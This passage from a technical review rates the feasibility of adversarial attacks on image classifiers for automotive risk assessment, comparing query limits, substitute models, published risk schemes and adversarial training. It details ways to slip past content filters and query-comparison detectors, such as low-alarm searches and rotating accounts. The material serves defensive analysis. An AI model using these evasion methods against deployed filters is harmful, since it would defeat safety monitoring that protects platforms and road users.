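| 1,752 | 29 minutes: 0 points | 29 hours: 1 point | 18 days: 4 points |
| 10,000 | 3 hours: 0 points | 7 days: 1 point | 100 days: 17 points |
| 100,000 | 28 hours: 1 point | 69 days: 17 points | 2.7 years: 19 points |

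Lockouts can matter more than the query rate. Suppose a system answers one query a second but locks for an hour after every 100. The 10,000 queries then take just over four days, including 99 lockouts, and score 1 point. With 24-hour lockouts, they take 99 days and score 17 points.

The top row also shows how quickly a better attack can remove the protection. At 100 queries a day, an analyst in 2020 could reasonably have given 4 points for an attack that takes 1,752 queries, but an attack that takes 39 gets none. One published scheme calculates the smallest number of queries over an attack tree, and its result needs the same conversion and regular updates.

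The analyst should check that the attacker has to go through a rate limit before relying on it. Someone who owns the product can often query it at the speed of its hardware. Debenedetti and colleagues mention phone authentication and self-driving systems as targets for decision-based attacks by people with physical access. Park and colleagues note that some accelerated systems process more than 1,000 images a second. At 1,000 images a second, 10,000 queries take ten seconds. Limits per account are also weak if accounts are easy to get. With 20 accounts at 100 queries a day each, 10,000 queries take five days.

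An attacker can split a search between accounts because many of its queries don't depend on each other. HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries to test random directions, and the attacker can submit a batch of these at once.

Real interfaces can also make an attack harder than it is in the laboratory. Ordinary image files store colour values in steps of 1/255, but many published attacks search in far smaller steps. Debenedetti and colleagues had to use the 1/255 step against a commercial detector of adult images. RayS then reached a median change of 32/255 after 225 queries, whereas on ResNet-50 it reached 8/255 after 328. Other services have been easier to attack, and Liu and colleagues needed only about 10 to 20 queries against four commercial image-labelling services. An analyst should look for a query count from the actual interface before adjusting a laboratory figure.

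Queries are different from the attempts that determine a success rate. An attacker may make 1,000 queries to compute one pattern and then try that pattern on the road several times, so the query time usually counts only once.

### Queries that raise an alarm

A plain count treats all queries alike, but some cost the attacker much more than others. Suppose someone wants to get a forbidden image past a social network's filter. Uploading a harmless picture has no consequences, while an upload that the filter flags counts as a violation and can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost as

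cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

In the decision-based attacks tested, half or more of the queries were flagged. These attacks work close to the decision boundary, so many of their queries land on the side that gets flagged. A binary search, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, lands there about half the time, as do tests of random directions around a point on the boundary.

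Random tests are hard to make less conspicuous, but binary searches are not. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced them with searches that start on the permitted side and move in small steps until the first flag. The problem is the same as finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when there are few eggs to break. For an interval of 1,000 steps, the options are roughly these:

| Search | Queries | Flags |
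|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 |
| Coarse steps, then fine ones | up to 63 | 2 |
| One step at a time | up to 1,000 | 1 |

Against the commercial detector, the low-alarm version of RayS made 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The original made only 225, but 172 of them were flagged. If an account could receive seven flags before the attacker had to replace it, the low-alarm attack would use up 12 accounts and the original attack would use up 25. An attacker with a single account and a limit of ten flags could make about 13 queries with the original attack.

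How many points this adds depends on how hard it is to get accounts. If opening one takes an hour, 25 accounts take just over a day and add at most 1 point for elapsed time. If each account requires a verified identity, accounts are much harder to get, and the analyst should score that difficulty under window of opportunity.

Avoiding flags can greatly increase the total number of queries. For attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 compared with the best earlier attack, but total queries rose at least 350-fold. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) apply this tradeoff to X, which allows 2,400 posts per account per day. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would use up about 10 accounts because of the flags and about 400 because of the daily limit. Posting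 the million unflagged queries from one account would take over a year.

Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that can be adjusted to any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an ordinary one. The attacks divide the search interval according to that ratio rather than halving it, which makes a flag less likely at each step. When a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as their method. An analyst can't calculate these costs from the total query count alone, so testers should report flagged queries separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend.

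These penalties apply to attacks on filters for malware, fraud or forbidden content. A road-sign classifier has no forbidden label, so an attacker faces no penalty when it classifies a stop sign correctly. Unless the manufacturer adds a separate monitor, every query carries the same risk for the attacker.

### Detectors that compare queries

The images an attack submits during its search tend to resemble each other, so some monitors compare each new query with earlier ones and block users who submit many near-copies. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, works this way, but Liu and colleagues report that it detected none of their attacks. This may be partly because their attack needs few queries, which gives the detector less to compare.

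This test shows that a detector's performance against older attacks doesn't justify awarding points for it. It doesn't show that monitoring is useless, because it covers only one detector and the attack's designers ran it. A detector on the manufacturer's server also adds nothing if attackers can run the model offline on a device they own, because it never receives their queries.

### Attacks with a substitute model

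An attacker with a similar model can compute the change on that model and submit only the result. Debenedetti and colleagues call such transfer attacks perfectly stealthy because they make no queries to the target during the search, but say their success rates are limited. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best combination of two transfer methods reached an average success rate of 78.5% for untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit. If that success rate is enough for the threat scenario, a rate limit of 100 queries a day adds no time to the attack.

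Attackers can also start with the substitute and use queries to correct its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found these attacks the most efficient in both the score-based and decision-based groups. The substitute has to suit the target, though. Park and colleagues used the same normally trained substitute against two versions of one classifier. Within 1,000 queries, their attack succeeded on 79.2% of images for the normally trained version and 22.5% for the adversarially trained one. Part of that drop may come from the mismatch in training, because Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. Repeating the test with an adversarially trained substitute would show how large that part is.

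If no suitable substitute model is public, the attacker can train one on the target's answers, but this also takes queries, some of which may be flagged. The analyst should rate the attack with a substitute and the attack without one as separate paths, because a large query count from a test without a substitute does not show how feasible the attack is with one.

### Computing time

White-box and transfer attacks run on the attacker's own machines, where the only limit is computing power. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) compared 576 white-box attacks, most of them built by recombining parts of known ones. They measured the attacker's budget by both the amount of computation and the size of the change to the input. For each budget, they recorded the lowest model accuracy that any attack achieved. The resulting curve represents a hypothetical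 attacker who always picks the best attack, and they ranked the real attacks by their distance from it.

The ranking of attacks by speed changed with the dataset, the threat model, and whether the model had adversarial training. The fastest attack in a published benchmark may therefore be slow against the product under assessment, and vice versa. The curve for the imaginary attacker is a safer basis for a rating than any single attack, because a real attacker can also try several.

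Sheatsley and colleagues also point to extra computation in some attacks that researchers have largely overlooked. Many attacks only compute how one overall error value changes with each pixel, but others compute this for the score of every class. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, the second kind computes about 150 million values per step instead of 150,000.

Even a thousandfold difference in time per step may not affect the rating. An attack of 1,000 steps finishes in ten seconds if each step takes a hundredth of a second, and in under three hours if each step takes ten seconds. Both would score zero points for elapsed time.

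Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, measures computing time with survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with how long something lasts before it fails. In general, if S(t) is the probability that a model still resists after an attack has run for time t, then

expected survival time = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

If attacks usually defeat a model within seconds, its survival time is short, even if it would pass a test that stops after one second. Meyers's Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH) compares the time an attack needs with the time needed to train the model. It is meant to help developers reject weak designs early. In large-scale experiments, he found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, where the work grows in proportion to the size of the task. This gives attackers a computational advantage over defenders.

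The survival curve is useful for a feasibility rating because it shows how long an attack must run to reach the required success rate. Comparing survival time with training time is less useful. Suppose two models both survive for ten minutes, but one took an hour to train and the other ten days. The second manufacturer used 240 times as much computing time for the same resistance, which is a good reason to change the design, but the attacks are equally feasible because both take ten minutes.

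### Why human work usually dominates

Elapsed time includes the work of developing the attack, and running the finished program is often the shortest part. Hamon and Junklewitz had to repair published code first, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that many decision-based attacks need substantial changes before they work on a real system.

If an expert needs three weeks to adapt an attack and the computation takes a day, the total is 22 days, or 4 points. A computer ten times as fast would save less than a day and leave the points unchanged. Attackers can also rent more machines to finish sooner. The analyst should then consider the rental cost under equipment and count only the shorter computing time. Computing time matters mainly when it runs to weeks and the attacker can't split the work across machines.

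Query limits can still slow down attackers who have finished code. Suppose the same expert also needs 10,000 queries to the live system. At 100 queries a day, the whole attack takes 121 days and scores 17 points. Someone who receives the code but has to run a new search still needs 100 days, which also scores 17. At one query a second, the expert's attack takes about three weeks (4 points), while the second attacker needs three hours (0 points). If the expert's pattern works on every unit, the second attacker doesn't need to search, so the query limit no longer provides any protection.

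## Published schemes that combine test results with feasibility

Six schemes for assessing the risk of attacks on machine-learning models, published between 2020 and 2026, differ widely in how they treat a measured success rate. Some leave it out, some multiply it by other estimates, and some use it to calculate an expected loss. None converts a test result into one of the four feasibility levels of ISO/SAE 21434, and the only scheme that rates feasibility in levels uses no test results.

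The lack of a fixed method also makes risk assessments harder to check. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who carry out assessments under ISO/SAE 21434, describe how difficult it is to judge whether different threat-modelling approaches are adequate when the standard only recommends methods for rating feasibility.

A simple way to compare the schemes is to check how their output changes when an attack's success rate falls from 80% to 40%. An attacker would then need six independent attempts instead of two for a 95% chance of success. If each attempt takes ten minutes, the attack-potential approach assigns zero points for elapsed time in both cases, so the rating stays the same.

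### Levels set by judgement

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply TARA to the camera-based perception of highly automated cars, together with the hazard analysis that carmakers use for accidental malfunctions. They rate nine threat scenarios as low, medium or high in feasibility and give a reason of a few words for each. These are four of them:

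| Threat scenario | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker puts manipulated images into the training data | High | Easy injection |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | Needs physical proximity |
| An object unlike the training data makes the network fail | Medium | Rare input |
| An attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low | Detectable if monitored |

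The reasons refer to different things. An input's rarity matters for accidents, but an attacker can put a rare object on the road on purpose. Detectability depends on whether the manufacturer has installed a monitor, so the "low" in the last row may hold only for some cars.

The need for physical proximity doesn't lead to a "medium" rating under either of the standard's approaches. If a sticker counts as physical access, the attack-vector approach gives very low feasibility. In the attack-potential table, proximity would mainly affect the window of opportunity, which contributes at most 10 points, and without points for anything else the feasibility would still be high.

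A fall in the sticker's success rate from 80% to 40% wouldn't change the rating, because the reason for it doesn't concern anything a robustness test measures. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend adversarial training against the sticker but don't re-rate the threat with the training in place. They acknowledge that the risk levels are their own subjective judgement, without incident data or validation by several experts. They aimed to find the weaknesses that most need investigation, and coarse levels may be enough for that. To defend the "medium" rating, an analyst would have to add evidence about the work involved.

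### Multiplication in an attack tree

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into ways of reaching it, and then into the steps that each way requires. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, add branches for machine learning to such a tree. Each scenario at the bottom has a list of methods for computing adversarial examples and a list of conventional steps, such as obtaining information about the model or putting stickers on the sign. They calculate an attack probability from the bottom up:

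method = measured error rate × ease of use

list of methods = highest value among the methods

conventional steps = product of their probabilities

scenario = list of methods × conventional steps

branch = sum of (weight × value) over its sub-branches

The error rate comes from a test, and the analyst assigns the other numbers. The ease of use is 0.9 for methods in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library, and 0.7 for the rest. Each conventional step gets a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. The weights represent how often attackers take each branch. Where all three types of attack are possible, white-box attacks get a weight of 0.1, attacks through a substitute model 0.3 and query-based attacks 0.6.

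In a hypothetical scenario, a library method fools the classifier on 80% of images and another method on 90%. Their values are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the attacker chooses the library method. With two conventional steps at 0.1 and 0.05, the scenario's value is 0.72 × 0.005 = 0.0036, and a weight of 0.6 reduces its contribution to the total to 0.00216. If the library method's success rate falls to 40%, its value drops to 0.36 and the attacker switches to the other method at 0.63. Halving the library method's success rate therefore lowers the result by only an eighth. The calculation sensibly accounts for the attacker's switch, which a single success rate can't do.

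Yamaguchi and Aoki tried the method on classifiers for German road signs, chest X-rays and pictures of clothing. They used 13 attack methods in all and measured each error rate on 50 images. With so few images, a measured error rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 63%.

The attack tree for stop sign recognition had seven scenarios, nine entries for attack methods and 23 for conventional steps. The attack probability was 5.39 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 18,600, compared with 1.05 × 10⁻³ for the clothing classifier and 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ for the X-ray classifier.

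The product of these probabilities is hard to interpret because the error rate is a share of images, the weights are shares of attackers, and the conventional probabilities could come from records such as annual crime reports. The result is neither a probability per attempt nor one per year. The assigned probabilities also affect it far more than the tests do. The probabilities for two conventional steps can multiply to anything between 0.0001 and 0.01, a hundredfold range, whereas a fall in the error rate from 80% to 40% changes the result by a factor of two at most.

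The tree also gives a minimum number of queries, for black-box attacks only. For each scenario, the analyst adds the queries for the method and the conventional steps, then takes the lowest sum. The result for the road signs was 215 queries. This figure is easier to use in a feasibility rating than the probability because the analyst can convert it into time. At one query a second, 215 queries take less than four minutes and score 0 points for elapsed time. At 100 a day, they take just over two days and score 1 point. However, the minimum does not account for success rates, so the scenario with the fewest queries may seldom work.

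### Why adversarial training raised the attack probability

Yamaguchi and Aoki then compared four defences for the clothing classifier, the first of which was adversarial training. For the second, they made substitute models less accurate by training them on half the data. For the third, they made access to the model harder by halving the probability of that conventional step. The fourth was a modelled query limit, under which the system blocks an account that sends more than the calculated minimum of 50 queries.

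| Defence | Attack probability | Share of the undefended value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | 150% |
| Weaker substitute models | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | 99% |
| Harder query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 51% |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7% |
| Adversarial training + weaker substitutes | 1.58 × 10⁻³ | 150% |
| Adversarial training + harder query access | 7.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 76% |
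| Adversarial training + query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% |
| Weaker substitutes + harder query access | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 51% |
| Weaker substitutes + query limit | 2.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6% |
| Harder query access + query limit | 2.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6% |

Adversarial training prevented the white-box attacks and reduced the error rates of most substitute-model attacks to zero. But the error rate rose for one query-based method in the easiest scenario. Query-based attacks made up about 97% of the undefended total, since a query limit that stopped them all left only 2.7%. The increase therefore outweighed all the reductions elsewhere. Yamaguchi and Aoki don't explain why the error rate rose.

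With the query limit in place, the weakness no longer counted, and adversarial training roughly halved what was left. The query limit therefore contributed a factor of about 38 to the combined eightyfold reduction, and the training contributed a factor of about 2. Only the factor of 2 comes from measurements of the defended model.

The larger factor depends on the assumption that an attacker can't open another account, because Yamaguchi and Aoki set the value of every method that needs more than 50 queries to zero. They also derived this limit from the methods they had tested. Liu and colleagues have since published an attack that needed a median of 39 queries on a different classifier, so a limit of 50 may no longer stop every query-based attack.

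The weights also exaggerate the query limit's benefit. An attacker in the tree picks the best method within a scenario but doesn't move to the best scenario, so when the query limit closes a branch, its weight of 0.6 stays there, as if those attackers gave up. If they moved to the white-box and substitute-model branches in the existing proportions, the remaining value could be up to 2.5 times as high, and the query limit would reduce the attack probability by as little as a factor of 15. ISO/SAE 21434's example rule avoids this problem because it gives the threat scenario the rating of its most feasible path.

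The table is still useful to analysts because it shows how defences overlap. Making query access harder halves the attack probability when it is the only defence, but adds almost nothing when a query limit has already closed the branch. For a similar reason, weakening the attacker's substitute models adds nothing to adversarial training. An analyst who added up the separate benefits would miss both overlaps.

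### Success rates from the literature

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present a largely automated scheme for owners of machine-learning systems who know little about attacks on them. It covers adversarial examples, data poisoning, model theft and attacks that slow a model down. The owner answers a questionnaire with one kind of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee, and a language model first rewords the questions to suit the system. The answers become scores between 0 and 1. The calculation for each attack then has five steps:

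1. Multiply the scores of all the conditions that the attack requires, such as the ability to change training data or the amount of feedback from the model. Do this separately for digital and physical attacks. The result is F.
2. Take logarithms and rescale them, so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1:

   normalised feasibility = (log(F + ε) − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

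   The minimum and maximum run over all attacks on the list, and ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero.
3. Multiply the normalised feasibility by an average success rate from published papers. This gives a likelihood L for each form of the attack.
4. Combine the two forms:

   overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − L for digital) × (1 − L for physical)

5. Multiply by the impact and by 10 to get a risk score, with a maximum of 10.

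If an attack has only one form and its success rate falls from 80% to 40%, its risk score halves. But the rate comes from the literature, so testing the owner's model does not change it. An analyst could use a measured rate in the formula instead.

#### Feasibility relative to a list

The rescaling in the second step removes the information that an absolute feasibility rating needs. Suppose three attacks on one system have products of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while on another system every attack is a hundred times less feasible, with products of 0.009, 0.005 and 0.001. Both systems get the same normalised values of 1, 0.73 and 0, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

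The values also depend on which other attacks are on the list. The last column below shows the effect of adding an impossible attack to the first system's list, with ε set to one millionth as an example.

| Product of the scores | Normalised feasibility | With an impossible attack on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0 | not on the list | 0 |

The third attack rises from 0 to 0.84 although nothing about it has changed. With ε = 0.001, it would rise only to 0.68. An attack-potential score avoids both problems because the points for each factor are fixed before the analyst looks at any other attack.

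Normalised values can still rank the attacks on one system, which is the main purpose of FRAME, but they are less reliable for comparing systems. Shapira and colleagues interpret a satellite system's high scores, up to 7.389, as a sign of how critical its operation is, though part of any difference between systems may come from the rescaling.

#### Rates measured on other systems

For the success rates, Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract results from papers published since 2010. They checked 50 of its records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. If the collection contains the same attack on the same kind of system, FRAME uses only those records. Otherwise it relaxes the match step by step and gives closer matches more weight:

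success rate = sum of (weight × average rate at each level of similarity) ÷ sum of the weights

If papers on similar models report an average of 80%, papers on the wider field report 50%, and the first group gets three times the weight, the estimate is 72.5%. The records contain the attack's characteristics, the model and the dataset, but Shapira and colleagues don't list the perturbation budget or the number of attempts among the fields. Without these, an average can mix a single attempt at 2/255 with a thousand attempts at 16/255. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which would push the average up.

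#### Two formulas that don't fit their descriptions

Shapira and colleagues write that the impact score rises with the number of impacts and their severity. The printed formula is

impact = product of (1 − severity) over all impacts

This formula gives severe impacts a lower score than mild ones. Two severe impacts of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, while two mild ones of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An impact with the maximum severity of 1 would reduce the whole risk score to zero. The intended formula is probably 1 minus the product, which gives 0.98 for the severe pair and 0.28 for the mild one, and has the same form as the fourth step. The software may calculate the impact correctly, but readers can't verify this from the published scores because the owners' answers are confidential.

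FRAME also miscalculates the effect of adversarial training. When training mitigates an attack, FRAME multiplies the old risk score by the success rate that papers report after such training, but the old score already includes the success rate before training. In the published example, an attack with a score of 6.0 and a success rate of 30% after training gets a new score of 1.8. If the rate before training was 80%, replacing it with 30% would give 6.0 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25. The formula would cut the risk by a fifth even if the defence did nothing and the success rate stayed at 80%.

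This affects the priorities the owner sees. In a case study of a model that ranks customer reviews, the two attacks with adversarial examples fell from scores of 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678, below three attacks the training doesn't address. With the correction for a starting rate of 80%, they would have fallen to 2.24 and 2.10. The order would have stayed the same, but a lower starting rate could have changed it.

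#### What the validation covers

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems from different organisations, including a malware filter for email and a controller for mobile-network traffic. Developers and researchers who worked with each system said whether they agreed with FRAME's five top-ranked attacks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then discussed each case as a group. On average, they rated the accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10 and that of the individual attack scores 9.2.

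The validation is good evidence that specialists find the rankings plausible, but weaker evidence that the rankings are right, because the experts saw the results before judging them and didn't first make their own list. It also didn't include attacks on the six systems, so there is no measured effort or success rate to compare with the scores. The experts found one gap and suggested a question about query volume, since monitoring can make attacks with many queries less feasible.

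### Separate indicators for effort

Schröder and Breier measure the attacker's effort and leave the results uncombined. Their case study is a poisoning attack on a classifier for German road signs. They changed half of the training data so that a hidden pattern would later make the model output a label of their choice. For the effort, they recorded:

- 21 steps, made up of 10 for the attacker's knowledge, 6 for the goal and 5 for making the attack target a particular label
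- 1,037 seconds for training the model and running the attack
- 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory

The scheme reports steps, seconds and megabytes separately, on the grounds that no common scale exists for them. The attack-potential table is a common scale, but these measurements fit it badly. Seventeen minutes scores zero points for elapsed time, and an ordinary gaming graphics card would probably count as standard equipment, which also scores zero. The table has no entry for steps. Choosing a hidden pattern and training a substitute classifier each count as one step, although the second takes far more work.

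The indicators omit the main obstacle, which is getting access to the training data. This may be very hard for an attacker who wants to change half of a carmaker's data, and the measured 17 minutes begin only after the attacker has access. In the attack-potential table, this obstacle would be scored under window of opportunity and knowledge of the item.

The damage value also needs correction. Schröder and Breier subtract four quality measures of the attacked model from 1 and add the results. They report a total of 4.62, but their own measurements give 3.89:

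| Measure | After the attack | 1 minus the value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average recall | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| F1 score, which combines precision and recall | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Sum | | 3.89 |

Since none of the four measures can be below zero, the sum can't exceed 4, and 4.62 is impossible under the stated method. The value for the unattacked model is also inconsistent, since Schröder and Breier report 0.1, but the measures of 0.94, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.94 give 0.22. They base their conclusion that the risk is critical on heavy damage, low effort and the absence of countermeasures, using risk classes from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, so it doesn't depend on the exact figure.

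A less successful attack would lower the damage value and leave the effort values unchanged. The impact rating in ISO/SAE 21434 does not depend on the success rate, because a collision is equally severe whether the attack works on 40% or 80% of images. An analyst who used the damage value as the impact rating in a TARA would therefore count the test result toward impact instead of feasibility.

### Expected loss instead of levels

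Two schemes from Neurocat, a company in Berlin, calculate an expected loss instead of using feasibility levels. This suits a definition of risk based on the probability and size of a loss, like the one in the draft European standard for AI cybersecurity.

#### Success that nobody notices

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, start from the product

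risk = probability of damage × size of damage

and treat the size of the damage as constant. Damage occurs when an attack succeeds and nobody detects it:

probability of damage = P(success) × P(undetected, given success)

To estimate this, the tester runs every attack available to the attacker on each image and keeps the smallest change that works. The tester also needs a detection curve, which gives the probability u(d) that a change of size d goes unnoticed. The estimate is the average over all n images,

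probability of damage ≈ (u(d₁) + u(d₂) + … + u(dₙ)) ÷ n

where images that resist every attack count as zero.

Suppose the smallest successful changes for three images are 1/255, 4/255 and 16/255, and no change succeeds on a fourth. If reviewers miss these changes 95%, 60% and 10% of the time, the probability of damage is (0.95 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 41%. A test with a fixed budget of 8/255 would give a success rate of 50%, as if reviewers missed every change up to 8/255 and caught every larger one.

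The detection curve also gives a better estimate of how much the probability of damage falls when a success rate drops from 80% to 40% at a fixed budget. If the defence only increased the size of the necessary changes from 7/255 to 9/255, reviewers would notice them about as often as before, and the probability would barely fall. It would fall substantially if the attack no longer worked on those images with changes of any size.

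Someone has to measure the detection curve with people or with the actual monitoring system. Klemenc and Trittenbach propose reducing this work by fitting one curve per application and reusing it for every model version. This works only if the size of a change largely determines whether reviewers notice it. That is doubtful for physical attacks, because a sticker and a shadow of the same size under a given norm can look very different.

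The paper's own experiment had no human reviewers. It tested four classifiers on 200 CIFAR-10 images, with three attack methods at eight settings each, and used the classifiers' average resistance in place of a detection curve.

| Model | Probability of damage | Success rate at 2/255 | Success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without special training | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
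| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

Engstrom-Robust does better than Rice-Overfit at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and worse at 8/255. Using the single figure avoids having to choose a budget, but the two models differ by only 0.01 on it, which is too little to rank them on 200 images.

With this substitute curve, the figures are purely relative. The four values in the table average 0.49, and the average would be about one half for any set of models that attacks can eventually defeat on every image, so four very robust models would get about the same average as four fragile ones. Klemenc and Trittenbach present this version only as a way to compare models, and a value of 0.33 doesn't mean a one-in-three chance of damage.

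Effort affects the calculation only through the choice of attacks. An attacker without access to the model's internals can't use methods that need gradients, so the tester leaves those out. As with graded biometric fakes, an analyst could repeat the calculation for sets of attacks that take different amounts of effort, then score the effort of the easiest set that is good enough.

#### Weighted scenarios

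Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, combine attacks with ordinary disturbances such as rain and fog. They average the loss over many inputs and many changes to those inputs, separately for each set of conditions. They call the results key risk indicators and add them up with weights:

total risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₘρₘ, where the weights α sum to 1

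Here ρ is the average loss under one set of conditions, and α can represent how often those conditions occur. The loss function can give more weight to dangerous errors. For example, missing a pedestrian on the road can add more to the loss than missing one on the pavement.

Schwerdtner and colleagues mention a city with regular rain and fog and a 0.1% chance of an attack on a street sign. The error rates and the other weights in this calculation are hypothetical, and each misreading counts as a loss of 1:

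| Conditions | Weight | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 79.9% | 2% | 1.60% |
| Rain or fog | 20% | 10% | 2.00% |
| Attack on a sign | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.68% |

How much the defence lowers the total depends almost entirely on the weight given to the attack. If the attack's success rate falls to 40%, the total drops to 3.64%, a reduction of about 1%. With equal weights for the three rows, the same improvement would reduce the total from 30.7% to 17.3%.

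That weight is hard to justify without a feasibility rating. Attackers may well try an attack more often once it becomes easy and reliable, whereas rain doesn't become more frequent when a classifier handles it badly. An analyst who chooses 0.1% because the attack seems difficult has already judged its feasibility, so the calculation can't support that judgement.

Schwerdtner and colleagues don't address this problem in their case study. They compared 20 image classifiers under sensor faults, random noise, weather effects and three adversarial attacks, counted any change of label as a loss, and took a plain average of the indicators. The separate indicators are more informative than this average. They show that changing the training loss function made the classifiers much more robust to the adversarial attacks but hardly changed their robustness to the other disturbances, which the average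 alone wouldn't reveal.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Inputs | Output | Treatment of effort | Feasibility level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Threat scenarios and expert judgement | A level and a short reason | Part of the judgement | Yes, one of three, without test results |
| Yamaguchi and Aoki | Measured error rates, query counts, assigned weights and probabilities | Attack probability and minimum number of queries | Ease-of-use weight for each method; probabilities for conventional steps | No |
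| Shapira and colleagues | Questionnaire answers and success rates from papers | Risk score from 0 to 10 and a ranking | Product of condition scores, rescaled against the other attacks | No |
| Schröder and Breier | Model quality after the attack, steps, time and hardware use | One damage value and three effort values | Measured but not combined | No, though they judge the overall risk critical |
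| Klemenc and Trittenbach | Smallest successful changes, a detection curve and the size of the damage | Probability of damage and expected loss | Only through the choice of attacks | No |
| Schwerdtner and colleagues | Test inputs, disturbances, a loss function and scenario weights | Expected loss, in total and for each set of conditions | Only through the scenario weights | No |

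## Crediting adversarial training and other defences

An analyst credits a defence by giving an attack path a lower feasibility rating because of it. Adversarial training is the most studied defence against adversarial examples. Developers can usually show that it lowers attack success rates on a benchmark, but it may not make an attack harder to carry out.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the model's average error low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error low even after an attacker has changed every image within a budget:

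minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

Here δ is the change to image x, and the loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. The attacker solves the inner problem and the developer solves the outer one. For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

1. It starts from the original images, often with a small random change.
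2. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls any change that has left the budget back to the edge.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
5. It updates the parameters so that the model gives the changed images their correct labels.

Steps 2 to 4 are themselves an attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one, so adversarial training doesn't provide the kind of guarantee a certificate does. With ten attack steps per update, adversarial training also takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

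Some developers save time with faster versions of adversarial training that take fewer steps. The model may then learn to resist only the short attack it sees in training, and its resistance to longer attacks collapses, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that is very strong when it works but collapses half the time. With an added guard, all four runs avoided collapse and kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. A supplier who reports only that it used a fast method has therefore not shown that the shipped model is robust.

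### Current results and their cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary classifiers. The last column below covers only models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and budget | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
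|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Bunzel's average loss on CIFAR-100 rises to 17.5 points when similar architectures stand in for missing ones. That figure is probably too high, because for the leading model Bunzel subtracts 95.34%, which the paper elsewhere gives as the stand-in's accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10.

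The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the 2026 leaders are two years old. The leaderboard may also understate achievable robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an ImageNet result 11.4 points above the previous ℓ∞ record, using a very large model trained on web-scale data, but the leaderboard's top ImageNet model comes from another paper.

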